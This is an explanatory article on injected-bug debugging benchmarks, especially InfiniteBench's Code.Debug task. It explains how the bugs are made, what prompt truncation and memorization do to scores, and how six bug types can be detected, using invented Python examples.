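# Injected-bug code debugging benchmarks built from software packages: how the bugs are made and what the multiple-choice format measures

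## Finding the one broken function in a whole software package

An injected-bug benchmark tests whether a language model can find a bug that someone has deliberately put in one place in working code. The code is usually a complete published software package, as long as a book, and the model usually picks its answer from four named functions. The best-known test of this kind is Code.Debug, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *∞BENCH* as part of a benchmark for very long inputs. Most people write the benchmark's name as InfiniteBench, the spelling used in the project's code repository.

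A very small invented example has all the parts. Suppose a package called `shop` has three files:

```python
# shop/cart.py
class Cart:
    def __init__(self):
        self.items = []

    def add(self, name, price):
        self.items.append((name, price))

    def total(self):
        return sum(price for name, price in self.items)

# shop/tax.py
class Tax:
    def rate(self, country):
        return 0.20 if country == "UK" else 0.10

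    def apply(self, amount, country):
        return amount * (1 + percent)

# shop/receipt.py
class Receipt:
    def header(self, shop_name):
        return shop_name.upper()

    def line(self, name, price):
        return f"{name}: {price:.2f}"
```

The middle file used to contain one more line, `percent = self.rate(country)`, just above its last `return`. The designer of the test deleted it. Python still loads all three files without complaint, but the first call to `Tax.apply` stops with an error, because nothing gives `percent` a value. The model receives the three files as one text, together with the information that exactly one function contains a deliberate error, and chooses from this list:

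- A. `Cart.total`
- B. `Receipt.line`
- C. `Tax.apply`
- D. `Tax.rate`

The answer is C. A programmer finds it in seconds, mostly by noticing that the name `percent` appears only once. A careful reader also checks that `percent` isn't defined at the top of the file or imported from another one. The shop code is about 200 tokens long (tokens are the units in which models read text), while the average Code.Debug input has 114,700.

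### The terms

A package is source code, usually in many files, that developers publish for other people to install. The Code.Debug packages come from PyPI, Python's public package index. A function is a named block of code that does one job. Many functions sit inside a class, which groups them with the data they work on, so the option `Tax.apply` refers to the function `apply` in the class `Tax`.

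A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, and less than that in code, where brackets, indents and odd names use many tokens. The average package's 114,700 tokens would be about 86,000 words of English prose, the length of a novel. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. When InfiniteBench appeared, GPT-4 had a window of 128,000 tokens, so the average package only just fitted, and Zhang and colleagues allowed packages of up to 256,000. Windows have since grown, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) lists 256,000 tokens each for Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, two models with freely downloadable weights.

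The missing line in `Tax.apply` is an injected bug, an error deliberately added to working code at a known location. Fault localization means identifying where in the code a bug lies. It is much narrower than ordinary debugging, because a model can answer C without explaining that a variable lacks a value or supplying the line that would repair the function. The model could also have guessed, since blind guessing among four options gets 25% right on average (the chance level), or 98 to 99 of the 394 questions in Code.Debug.

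Bugs also differ in how much a reader has to understand in order to see them. Three broad families matter here:

- A **syntax error** breaks the grammar of the language. `return sum(prices` lacks its closing bracket, and Python rejects the entire file before running any of it.
- A **reference error** uses a wrong or undefined name, or calls a function in a way that does not fit it. `return amount * (1 + percent)` is the shop's example. The file loads, and the trouble starts when the line runs. Some authors call this a semantic error.
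- A **logic error** runs and gives the wrong result, or never finishes. If `discount` is a percentage, `return price - price * discount / 10` takes off ten times too much, and no error message appears.

Of the three errors, only the logic error requires a reader to have some idea of what the function is for. Zhang and colleagues broke their functions in six ways. Five produce syntax or reference errors, and the sixth produces an infinite loop.

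### From hidden facts to hidden bugs

During 2023, several companies offered models with context windows of 100,000 tokens or more, but it was hard to tell how well the models used the full window. Zhang and colleagues noted that developers had typically trained language models on sequences of at most 8,000 tokens, and that existing long-text benchmarks averaged around 10,000 tokens.

One quick check was to hide something in a long text and ask the model to find it. Amirkeivan Mohtashami and Martin Jaggi did this in 2023 with a "pass key", a random five-digit number in the middle of irrelevant filler. In November of that year, Kamradt (2023) popularized the name *Needle In A Haystack*. Kamradt placed a random statement (the needle) in a long document (the haystack) and asked the model to retrieve it, varying the needle's depth and the document's length. Kamradt tested GPT-4 on 8 November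 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 on 21 November. The InfiniteBench repository dates from 22 November, so the two projects developed at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues credit Mohtashami and Jaggi's test as the forerunner of their own benchmark, InfiniteBench, which includes a version of it.

A hidden fact is easy to find when it is unrelated to the text around it and the model is told what to look for. All four models that Zhang and colleagues tested found more than 92% of the hidden pass keys, and GPT-4 found every one. A broken function is less conspicuous because it looks much like its neighbours, and a prompt that mentions only "an obvious error" gives the model no phrase to match against the text. In Code.Debug, the four function names listed as options are the only clues to where the bug is. Zhang and colleagues added them because without them no model could find even an unclosed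 bracket.

InfiniteBench has 12 tasks and 3,946 questions, in English and Chinese, drawn from five areas: retrieval, code, mathematics, novels and dialogue. Code.Debug supplies 394 of the questions. The only other code task, Code.Run, uses artificial programs in which small functions call one another and add or subtract numbers, and the model has to work out the final value. Zhang and colleagues class Code.Debug, like the tasks on novels and film scripts, as having "realistic context". That label fits the packages, which people wrote for use, but three of the paper's authors made the bugs by going through the packages and breaking one function in each.

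A few months later, *Bug In the Code Stack* (Lee, Sharma and Hu, 2024) introduced an explicitly needle-in-a-haystack test for code. It stacked short Python samples into documents of 500 to 16,000 tokens and inserted one syntax error. The model had to give the line number and type of the error, with no list of candidate locations. Lee, Sharma and Hu described it as, to their knowledge, the first benchmark of debugging in long source code, but Code.Debug was already out, with inputs about seven times as long as their longest.

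### What Code.Debug was for

The stated purpose of InfiniteBench was to test whether models can understand and reason over texts of more than 100,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues mention analyzing code repositories as one practical use of such models, but they did not set out to measure software repair. Debugging questions were included because they gave the model a long, real document and an answer that depended on one spot in it.

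OpenBMB, which hosts the project's code, says in *InfiniteBench* (2023) that the benchmark consists of tasks leading models can already do when the text is short, which "ensures that the performance degradation is only caused by the length of the contexts". That would be useful, because if a model spots an undefined variable in a 200-token file but misses the same error in a 200,000-token one, length is the likely cause.

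The paper does not show that input length is what makes Code.Debug hard. Zhang and colleagues compared short and long inputs, and performance generally fell as the inputs grew, but they tested only a subset of the tasks that a program can generate. Code.Debug was made by hand and has no short version in the paper, so a wrong answer may come from the length of the document, the difficulty of the bug, or the way the model handled the instructions. The reasoning behind the design is sensible enough, but a baseline on short files would have taken little work to add.

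### Who runs it now

Code.Debug has stayed in use longer than the models it first tested. One reason is Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-made evaluations that run on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire presented the library as a way to reduce duplicated work, since many organisations had been writing private versions of the same benchmarks. The institute built it with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, and Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it. Version 0.30.0 came out on 23 November 2026 (UK AI Security Institute, *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, 2026).

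Inspect Evals' *∞Bench* offers nine of the benchmark's twelve tasks, including all 394 Code.Debug questions. Its change log has entries from December 2025 and February 2026, but both concern housekeeping and are evidence only of upkeep. The catalogue in UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* lists InfiniteBench under "Reasoning", along with a needle-in-a-haystack test, and lists software repair benchmarks under "Coding". This grouping matches its authors' view of the benchmark.

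Recent published results come largely from engineers trying to reduce the memory and computation that long inputs require. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each word it writes. This cache gets large. *KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) cites about 26 gigabytes for a 100,000-token prompt on Qwen-2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model. KV cache compression discards part of the cache, while other methods shorten the prompt before the main model sees it. Either way, the engineers have to show that the model still works after losing most of its input, and a question whose answer depends on a few lines out of thousands is a demanding test of this.

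*NestedKV* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested its compression method on only two InfiniteBench tasks, Code.Debug and answering questions about English novels. Wesch and colleagues ran InfiniteBench on a single 10% sample, which for Code.Debug would mean about 39 questions. *Cross-Family Speculative Prefill* (Upasani, Raju and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to cut Code.Debug prompts from about 110,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 33,000 before a larger model answered. An earlier paper on processing prompts faster, *SALE* (2025), also used InfiniteBench to check accuracy.

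Ji, Raju and colleagues (2026) went furthest in *LongAttnComp*, centring their evaluation on Code.Debug. They describe the task as a combination of retrieval (locating the buggy region in a long codebase) and reasoning (interpreting what the code does). The four open models they tested scored between 67.5% and 86% on full-length inputs, compared with 39.59% for GPT-4 in 2024. The set-up does require retrieval, but the need for reasoning depends on the bugs, since a model can spot an unclosed bracket without interpreting the program.

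### Why designers like a bug whose place they know

Grading a repair takes work because someone has to check that the rewritten function behaves correctly, usually by running a test suite. A test suite is a set of small programs that call the code and compare the results with the expected ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* catalogue has several benchmarks that grade repairs this way. HumanEvalFix gives the model 164 buggy functions along with the tests they fail. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that users of real Python projects reported. Both need a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the model's code can run without doing harm.

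Even making the bug can require a package with a working test suite. In *BugPilot* (2025), a language model inserts the errors, and its instructions require each one to make an existing test fail and to be hard to notice when reading the code carefully.

A designer who only wants to test whether a model can locate the bug can skip all this. In the shop example, the correct answer is C, so grading a reply only requires comparing two letters. The designer doesn't have to install the package, find its dependencies, run it, or use a second model to judge an explanation. Any package of suitable length will work, even one without tests.

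Injecting bugs also lets the designer set the document length and bug position, which a collector of real bugs has to accept as found. Lee and colleagues placed bugs at five depths in documents of six lengths and repeated each combination five times, for 150 trials with most models. This let them test separately whether length or position made a bug harder to find. Their stricter answer format, which requires both the line and the type of error, also nearly eliminates lucky guesses. In a 1,000-line document with seven possible error types, a random guess has a 1 in 7,000 chance of being right.

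This exactness is limited because the designer knows about the inserted error but less about the rest of the package. Zhang and colleagues describe the other three functions in each question as bug-free, though nobody can guarantee that for published code. In the prompt, they ask for the function with "the most obvious errors", which allows for bugs in the others.

A benchmark's result depends on choices made at six steps, from selecting a PyPI package's files to interpreting the final percentage. The first step is deciding which files go into the document and in what order. The second is choosing the bug, since a missing bracket in `Tax.apply` would be easier to spot than a wrong tax rate in `Tax.rate`. The third is choosing the distractors, or wrong answers, which can be functions that might plausibly contain the bug or one-line functions that are obviously correct. Fourth, the prompt may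 or may not tell the model to copy out the four functions before it decides. Fifth, a scoring rule has to convert the model's response into A, B, C, D or no answer. Finally, someone takes the percentage as evidence that the model reads code carefully, or that it would find bugs nobody planted.

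## How a package becomes one long test document

Zhang and colleagues kept only PyPI packages whose complete text was between 64,000 and 256,000 tokens long. They counted with tiktoken, OpenAI's program for splitting text into tokens. Other models split text differently, so a package that just fits one model's 128,000-token window may overflow another's.

The lower limit probably excludes most of PyPI. Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell (2021), in *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI*, scanned all of the more than 197,000 packages then in the index and described them as generally small. A Code.Debug document is therefore an unusually large project, and it contains only that one project. Zhang and colleagues dropped packages that were too short, whereas for the film-script task in the same benchmark they padded short scripts with other scripts to reach 100,000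 tokens.

### Joining the files

Zhang and colleagues then copied the content of all the files in a package into a single file, with each file's relative path (its location within the package) before its content. For the shop, the document would start with the line `shop/cart.py` and the code of `Cart`, followed by `shop/tax.py` and the code of `Tax`. "All files" presumably includes readme files, settings and any tests the developers shipped. The paper's description of the task gives no rule for ordering the files.

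Judging by the order of that description, the authors inserted the bugs after this step, so they were editing one long text rather than a set of working files.

The published data file has one record per question. Each record has fields for an identifier, the document, the question, the answer and the options, according to the project documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *OpenBMB/InfiniteBench* index entry. No field gives the package's name or version, or the kind of bug.

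### What the joined text loses and keeps

The model has only the text of the code, whereas a programmer looking for a bug would normally run it. The project's documentation describes the target as a "crashing error", so the model has to work out by reading that a line would crash. It can read any tests in the package but can't run them.

Imports also lose their function. An import is a line such as `from shop.tax import Tax`, which makes Python load another file and fetch a name from it. The line is still in the document, but the model has to match it to the right path heading itself. If the import refers to an outside library, that library's code is usually missing, so the model can't check whether a call to it has the right number of arguments unless it already knows the library.

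Joining a package's files into one text also loses the order in which Python would load them, because the text shows them in one fixed order that may not match. Some real bugs depend on load order. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (2026) collected 1,429 import-related bugs from the histories of 1,302 Python projects, and many of the fixes kept the dependency but changed when the program used it.

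Turning a package into one document also removes folder navigation. A developer who suspects `Tax.apply` can open `shop/tax.py`, search for `percent` and jump to wherever it gets a value. In Code.Debug, the model receives everything at once and has no search tool. The path headings preserve the folder structure as text, but the options have the form `Class.function` without a path. If a package had a second `Tax` class with an `apply` method in `shop/legacy/tax.py`, the option `Tax.apply` would match both methods.

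The joined text keeps every line of code, with its comments, names and indentation, as well as the connections between files. A haystack made of small, unrelated code samples, like Lee and colleagues', has no such connections. In a real package, `Receipt.line` may take two arguments in one file while a call 80,000 tokens later passes three. Finding that error requires comparing two distant places, which is the kind of reading a long-input benchmark is supposed to require. How often Code.Debug requires it depends on which bugs it contains.

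### Cutting out the middle

When a document exceeded the model's context window, Zhang and colleagues removed the middle of the prompt and joined the two ends. They assumed that key information, such as instructions and book titles, usually comes near the start or the end. For Code.Debug, this keeps the opening instructions and the four options, which follow the code, but it may remove the bug, which can be anywhere in between.

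A cut through the middle of the shop package could leave this:

```
shop/cart.py
class Cart:
    def __init__(self):
        self.items = []

    def add(self, name, price):
        self.items.append((name, price))

    def total(self):
        return sum(price for shop_name.upper()

    def line(self, name, price):
        return f"{name}: {price:.2f}"
```

All of `shop/tax.py` is missing, including the broken function, but `Tax.apply` and `Tax.rate` are still listed as options. The join has also created a new error, an unclosed bracket in `Cart.total`, so a careful reader would answer A, which the scoring program would mark wrong. In a document of 100,000 tokens, the join will rarely fall inside one of the four listed functions. Losing the broken function is a much more common problem.

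Zhang and colleagues saw truncation remove answers in another task, where the model looks up a value in a long list of key-value pairs. As a result, the accuracy of Kimi-Chat, one of the four models, dropped steeply for answers in the middle of the list. The models also had different context windows. GPT-4 and YaRN-Mistral lost text from any package above about 128,000 tokens, while Claude 2 and Kimi-Chat had room for 200,000. The paper lists their Code.Debug scores side by side, although the models didn't all receive the same text for the longer packages.

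Inspect Evals' *∞Bench* follows the same rule of removing the middle. For GPT models, it counts tokens with tiktoken and cuts to the model's exact limit. For other models, it avoids loading a separate tokenizer for each by using a ratio of tokens to characters to estimate how many characters will fit. It then moves the cut to a natural boundary such as a space or symbol, but the cut can still fall inside a function. The developers report that results from the two methods did not differ significantly in testing. Both methods remove the middle, so this is not evidence that removing it is harmless.

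Researchers still cut prompts this way. *Moment-KV* (2026), a paper on cache compression, describes using half the token budget for the start of the prompt and half for the end in InfiniteBench's novel-summary task. A summary written without the middle chapters will be worse, but it can still earn partial credit. A Code.Debug question has only one relevant function, so if the cut removes it, the model loses the code it needs to answer.

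### A ceiling on the score

A rough model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a tester caps the input at 40,000 tokens and the document has the average length of 114,700. About 35% of the text survives. Suppose also that the bug is equally likely to be anywhere, that the model always recognizes the bug when it is visible, and that it otherwise guesses among the four options. Its expected score is

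0.35 + 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.51.

A model that finds every bug it reads would score 51%. Comparing that score with one on full documents would wrongly suggest that the model misses half of those bugs.

The model could do better than guess blindly. If it can see `Cart.total` and `Receipt.line` and both are clean, it can rule them out and choose between the two functions that are missing. Suppose that each of the three distractors survives the cut independently, with the same 35% chance. When the bug itself has gone, the possibilities are:

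| Clean distractors still visible | How often | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 1 in 4 |
| 1 | 44% | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 24% | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 4% | certain |

Weighted together, these give a 38% chance of a right answer, up from 25%. The expected score becomes 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.38, or about 60%. In general, if *v* is the share of the text that survives, the ceiling is *v* + (1 − *v*)/4 with blind guessing and *v* + (1 − *v*⁴)/4 with elimination. The range of package lengths in Code.Debug gives very different ceilings:

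| Package length | Input cap | Text surviving | Ceiling, blind guess | Ceiling, elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 40,000 | 63% | 72% | 84% |
| 114,700 | 40,000 | 35% | 51% | 60% |
| 256,000 | 40,000 | 16% | 37% | 41% |
| 256,000 | 128,000 | 50% | 63% | 73% |

Both formulas are simplifications. Functions from the same file tend to be kept or cut together, which makes elimination less useful. If all four options came from one short class, elimination would add almost nothing. Using the average package length also underestimates the average share kept, because short packages raise that share more than long ones lower it. The formulas don't apply when a program chooses what to keep by relevance, as the small model of Upasani and colleagues did, because a good selector can search for the four named functions.

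The 40,000-token cap comes from Chen and colleagues' test of NestedKV on 745 InfiniteBench questions, a number that matches all 394 Code.Debug questions plus the 351 on English novels. The inputs averaged 40.0 thousand tokens, the same as the cap. Since no package is below 64,000 tokens, practically every Code.Debug document must have lost over a third of its text. Limited memory is a strong reason for such caps. One older compression method that Chen and colleagues tried ran out of memory on all 100 Code.Debug inputs they gave it.

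A cap does little harm to a comparison between methods if they all receive the same shortened documents, but some comparisons don't meet that condition. *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?* (2024) describes a set-up for LongBench, another long-text benchmark, in which InfLLM and StreamingLLM received the full prompt and a limited memory budget, while H2O and KIVI received a prompt with its middle already removed. On Code.Debug, that set-up would let InfLLM and StreamingLLM find bugs that had been cut from the prompts given to H2O and KIVI.

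### Code the model may already know

PyPI packages are public, and developers train language models on public code, so a model's training data may include the original `shop/tax.py`, with the line `percent = self.rate(country)` intact. The model could then detect that the broken version differs from the text it predicts, without working out what the function does.

Zhang and colleagues guarded against this for novels by replacing the names of main characters, because the books and discussions of them are online. They describe no equivalent step for code, such as renaming functions and variables, and they didn't restrict the task to recently created packages.

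The best measurement of the effect comes from real bugs in Java. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) looked for 16,899 one-statement bugs and their fixes in The Stack v2, a public code collection that several open models trained on. The collection contained neither the bug nor the fix for 67% of the pairs, and only the fix for 14%. They then compared how predictable the bug and the fix were to each model, given the lines above.

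An injected bug resembles the group where only the fix was in the training data, because the working line was public and the broken one did not exist. StarCoder2-7B, a small code model, rated the correct version more predictable in 62% of pairs in that group, compared with 57% of pairs where neither version was in its training data. For SmolLM3, another small model, the figures were 54% and 56%. By this measure, training on the correct line helped StarCoder2-7B a little and did not help SmolLM3.

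That is somewhat reassuring, but it may not apply to Code.Debug. These were mistakes that programmers naturally make, and an unclosed bracket looks odd whether or not the model has seen the original. The models were also small. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found little difference between StarCoder2 versions of 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, but *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that code models memorize more as they get larger, and that they memorize frequent and simple snippets most. Memorization is therefore most likely to help when a large model is tested on a popular package. The same paper found that most of this memorization was approximate, which is little help in identifying one missing line.

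The benchmark has also been public for years. Its data file stores each broken package and its answer in the same record, so a newer model trained on the file could have learned the answers directly. Comparing a model's scores on the existing questions with its scores on new ones, made from packages published after its training ended, would show how much either kind of memory contributes.

### Bugs that were already there

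The "bug-free" distractors can contain bugs that were already in the packages they come from. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an AI agent look for bugs in 100 Python packages, 70 of them drawn at random from the 5,000 most downloaded on PyPI. The agent inferred rules the code should obey, ran tests to find violations, and produced 984 bug reports on 933 modules (a module is roughly one file or subfolder). The researchers checked a sample of 50 from the top-scoring 80% of reports and judged 56% of them valid. Even if every report in the bottom fifth was wrong, that rate suggests nearly one real bug for every two modules.

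A careful reader might have noticed several of these bugs. A function in an Amazon cloud package was meant to split a dictionary into chunks but returned the first chunk every time, because the code never moved its counter forward. A function in `tokenizers`, a widely used text-processing package, returned a colour code without its closing parenthesis. The maintainers of both packages accepted the fixes. If either function had been a distractor, a model that picked it would have been marked wrong even though the bug was real.

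Unnoticed bugs in the distractor functions probably affect few questions. If a package has 1,000 functions and ten contain such bugs, three distractors chosen at random would include at least one of the ten about 3% of the time, or in roughly 12 of the 394 questions. To be misled, the model would also have to notice that bug and consider it more obvious than the injected one. Developers usually find an undefined name or an unclosed bracket before they publish, so the bugs that survive tend to be subtler. Stronger models are more likely to notice these subtle bugs, so the problem grows as models improve.

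*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found related faults in other benchmarks by inspecting suspicious questions by hand. Wrong labels most often came from the rules used to construct the questions, including deliberate error injection, where the rule determined the label even when the other answer was better. Other wrong labels came from errors in the source material. A distractor containing a bug that was already in the package would combine both causes.

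Zhang and colleagues had at least two other annotators review each annotation, and they concede that tired annotators may still have made mistakes. They mention neither running tests nor using a static checker, a program that looks for errors without running the code. Running a static checker on each package before and after the edit could have confirmed most of the injected bugs and exposed any undefined names already present. It would have missed the faulty chunk function, because that function is valid Python.

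Users have had the data since then, but errors in it are hard to spot. In September 2024, Ecosyste.ms listed five open issues in the project's repository, across all twelve tasks. The low count is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because confirming a wrong one can mean searching a document as long as a novel. Duplicates are also hard to find because the records don't include package names, so a user has to compare the full documents. Two releases of the same package would share most of their text and still count as two questions.

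## The six kinds of bug inserted by hand

The three authors who made the Code.Debug bugs had about 131 packages each to break, if they split the work evenly. Zhang and colleagues describe each error as "deliberate and obvious" and list six methods:

1. deleting a variable declaration that the function needs
2. calling a function with the wrong number of arguments
3. creating an infinite loop
4. breaking the indentation
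5. replacing a variable or function name with an undefined one
6. adding a blatant syntax error, such as an unclosed bracket

The paper describes the methods in one sentence and doesn't show any broken functions from the dataset, so the examples below are invented in the style of the shop package.

For each method, it helps to know when the error would surface, how much code a reader has to see to notice it, and which of three kinds of static checker would catch it. Python's parser checks a file's grammar before running it. Linters such as Ruff and Pylint look for suspicious patterns, like a name that nothing defines. Type checkers such as mypy work out what kind of value each expression has and whether each call fits the function it calls.

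Mypy relies on annotations, which are optional notes in the code such as `price: float`. By default it skips any function that has none, and mypy's *Common issues and solutions* says that it won't report even an attempt to add a number to a piece of text in such a function. None of the shop's functions has annotations, so of the bugs below, mypy would by default report only those that break Python's grammar. The option `--check-untyped-defs` makes it check the code inside the functions too.

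### A deleted declaration

Python has no separate variable declarations. A program creates a variable by assigning it a value, so this method deletes the line with the first assignment.

```python
# before
def label(self, name, price, member):
    text = f"{name}: {price:.2f}"
    if member:
        saving = price * 0.05
        text += f" (saved {saving:.2f})"
    return text

# after
def label(self, name, price, member):
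    text = f"{name}: {price:.2f}"
    if member:
        text += f" (saved {saving:.2f})"
    return text
```

The file loads normally, and `label` still works for non-members. For a member, Python raises a `NameError` because `saving` has no value. A test suite that covered only non-members would pass.

A reader has to check the whole function and anything else in the file that could supply the name, such as an import. Linters automate this search. Astral's *undefined-name (F821)* describes the Ruff rule for names that nothing defines, and *undefined-local (F823)* covers local variables that a function reads before giving them a value. Pylint's equivalent of F821 is E0602. The example in Klocwork's *Undefined variable*, adapted from the Pylint guide, shows almost exactly this method. The faulty version prints `number + 2`, and the correct one has `number = 3` on the line above. mypy's *Error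 codes enabled by default* lists two matching checks, `name-defined` and `used-before-def`.

### The wrong number of arguments

```python
# before
def body(self, cart):
    rows = []
    for name, price in cart.items:
        rows.append(self.line(name, price))
    return "\n".join(rows)

# after
def body(self, cart):
    rows = []
    for name, price in cart.items:
        rows.append(self.line(name))
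    return "\n".join(rows)
```

An empty cart causes no trouble. With anything in the cart, the call to `line` fails with a `TypeError`.

The broken `body` looks correct by itself, so the reader has to find `Receipt.line` and see that it requires both a name and a price. The call without a price would be legal if the definition had `price=0`. Here the two functions belong to the same class, but in a real package the definition may be in another file. Some incorrect calls are easier to spot. Anyone who knows that Python's `len` takes one argument can see that `len(rows, 2)` is wrong.

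This method also makes two places in the code disagree, and a programmer could fix that by changing either one. The evidence that the call is at fault is indirect. The body of `line` uses the price, and other callers presumably pass it. If a question listed both `Receipt.body` and `Receipt.line` as options, the model would have to weigh that evidence, because only the function that the annotator edited counts as correct.

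Ruff's undefined-name rule doesn't catch a call with the wrong number of arguments, because every name exists. Pylint's check E1120 covers calls with too few arguments. The example in Klocwork's *No value for parameter* is a two-parameter function that receives one value. Pylint's *too-many-function-args / E1121* covers calls with too many. The corresponding check in mypy is `call-arg`. All three checks need access to the definition of the called function.

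### An infinite loop

```python
# before
def find(self, name):
    i = 0
    while i < len(self.items):
        if self.items[i][0] == name:
            return i
        i += 1
    return None

# after
def find(self, name):
    i = 0
    while i < len(self.items):
        if self.items[i][0] == name:
            return i
    return None
```

The broken `find` gives the right answer if the cart is empty or the wanted item comes first. Otherwise it compares the same item with the same name forever. Python reports no error, and someone has to stop the program, usually by pressing Control-C. According to the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions*, Python then raises a `KeyboardInterrupt`, which signals only that the user interrupted the program. An endless loop that also adds something to a list on every round can eventually use up the computer's memory and crash.

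The reader needs only the loop itself, but has to notice that its condition depends on `i` and that nothing changes `i`. The reader also has to judge that the function was meant to finish, because programmers write loops without a stopping condition on purpose. The same Python tutorial has a `while True` loop that asks the user for a number until it gets one, then exits through a `break`, and a web server waits for requests in a loop that may run for months.

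The usual checkers offer little help. The parser accepts the code because its grammar is correct. Among Pylint's basic checks, the warning about constant conditions covers `if` but not `while`, and the warning about unreachable code covers lines after a `return` or `raise`. Pylint's optional `while_used` extension would also flag the correct `find` if it reacts to any use of `while`, as its name suggests. Mypy's `--warn-unreachable` option reports code that can never run, so it might expose a bare `while True` with more code below it, but the condition in `find` looks like any other condition.

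Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop, but a checker could still recognize a case as simple as `find`.

### Broken indentation

Python uses indentation to show which lines belong to a loop, a condition or a function, where many other languages use brackets.

```python
# before
def total(self, discount):
    amount = 0
    for name, price in self.items:
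        amount += price
    return amount - discount

# after
def total(self, discount):
    amount = 0
    for name, price in self.items:
    amount += price
    return amount - discount
```

Python requires at least one indented line after a line that opens a loop. Here there is none, so Python does not load the file. The Python documentation's *Lexical analysis* illustrates four indentation errors: an indented first line, a missing indent, an unexpected indent, and a line that drops back to a level the code has not used before. The parser detects the first three, and the lexical analyser, which splits the text into symbols for the parser, detects the last. A reader can usually see each fault from two neighbouring lines.

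Some wrong indentation is perfectly legal, however. Suppose the annotator had moved the last line of `total` four spaces to the right:

```python
def total(self, discount):
    amount = 0
    for name, price in self.items:
        amount += price
        return amount - discount
```

This version loads and runs, but it returns after the first item, so a customer with ten items pays for one. San Diego State University's *Block structure*, a course text, has a similar pair of functions, where moving a `return` makes the function return nothing for some inputs. A parser can't detect either bug. Mypy could flag the one in the shop example if the function were declared to return a number, because an empty cart would now skip the loop and return nothing.

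Zhang and colleagues write of "causing indentation errors", which most naturally means errors that Python rejects. The phrase could also cover wrongly indented lines that Python accepts, and an annotator who moved a line without loading the file afterwards could have produced either kind.

### An undefined name

```python
# before
def apply(self, amount, country):
    percent = self.rate(country)
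    tax = amount * percent
    return amount + tax

# after
def apply(self, amount, country):
    percent = self.rate(country)
    tax = amount * percent
    return amount + taxes
```

This bug raises the same `NameError` as a deleted declaration, and the same linter rules catch it. It is slightly easier for a reader to spot because the edit leaves both an undefined name, `taxes`, and an unused variable, `tax`.

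A replaced function name can take more reading to spot. If the annotator had changed `self.rate(country)` to `self.rates(country)`, the reader would have to check that `rates` isn't defined in the class or in any class it inherits from. Those classes may be in other files or in outside libraries whose code isn't in the document. Ruff's undefined-name rule doesn't check what follows a dot, so catching this bug automatically takes a type checker, such as mypy with its `attr-defined` check.

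### A blatant syntax error

```python
# before
def header(self, shop_name, date):
    title = shop_name.upper()
    day = date.strftime("%d %B %Y")
    return f"{title} ({day})"

# after
def header(self, shop_name, date):
    title = shop_name.upper()
    day = date.strftime("%d %B %Y"
    return f"{title} ({day})"
```

Python lets an expression inside brackets continue over several lines, so a reader has to glance at the next line to be sure that the bracket isn't closed there. The reader can spot the fault without knowing what the function does.

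Python catches most syntax errors when it parses a file, as Real Python notes. In a package of many files, it usually parses a file when another part of the program first imports that file. The whole file then fails to load, so the error in `header` also makes `Receipt.line` unusable. Running the package would show that neither function can be used, but only the text of the code shows which one contains the error.

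Python's error message normally leads a programmer to the right area, but not always to the right line. The Python documentation warns that the parser may detect an error somewhere other than where it needs fixing. In its example, a colon is missing and the arrows point to the word after where the colon should be. Versions of Python before 3.10 often reported an unclosed bracket on the line below it. If the bracket was on the last line of a function, the error could be reported on the first line of the next function, and that function might be one of the four options.

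### When and where each bug shows

| Method | When it surfaces | What a reader must see | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted declaration | When the affected line runs | One function, and names defined elsewhere in the file | Ruff, Pylint, mypy* |
| Wrong number of arguments | When the call runs | The call and the definition of the called function | Pylint, mypy* |
| Infinite loop | Usually never as a crash; the program hangs | The loop, and a sense that it should end | No dedicated check in Python's parser, Pylint's basic set or mypy |
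| Broken indentation | When Python loads the file | Two neighbouring lines | Python's parser, and so any tool that parses the file |
| Undefined name | When the affected line runs | One function for a variable; the class and its parents for a function name | Ruff for a variable, mypy* for either |
| Blatant syntax error | When Python loads the file | One or two lines | Python's parser, and so any tool that parses the file |

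\* In functions without annotations, only with `--check-untyped-defs`.

For five of the six methods, the evidence of the bug is normally within a few lines of the affected function, so the other 114,000 or so tokens serve mainly as text to search through. Only a wrong argument count regularly requires the model to compare two separate pieces of code, and those may be close together. An undefined function name sometimes requires such a comparison too. Code.Debug is therefore a limited test of whether a model can connect distant parts of a package, although testing that was one reason for using real packages.

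Only the infinite loop is a logic error in the ordinary sense. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) sorted 5,072 bugs in model-written code into three main groups, syntax, runtime and functional, based on what the Python interpreter reported. A bug counted as functional only if the code showed neither of the other two types. By that scheme, the usual forms of Zhang and colleagues' methods give two kinds of syntax bug, three kinds of runtime bug and one kind of functional bug. None of the six methods is designed to produce a program that finishes and returns a wrong answer, which would also count as a functional bug.

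OpenBMB's description of the task uses the term "crashing error", which doesn't fit the infinite loop, because an endless `find` hangs without giving an error message. The prompt printed in the paper uses the phrase "obvious error" and doesn't mention crashing, so the description shouldn't have affected the models' answers, but it may mislead people who read the scores.

A parser alone would catch the broken indentation and the syntax errors. Ruff's check for undefined names would add the deleted declarations and most of the undefined names. Catching a call with the wrong number of arguments takes a tool that can follow the call to its definition. Together, these tools would find every kind of bug on the list except the endless loop, without using any information about what the program is for. Whether a model needs to understand the program's purpose to find these bugs is a separate question.

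### The missing breakdown

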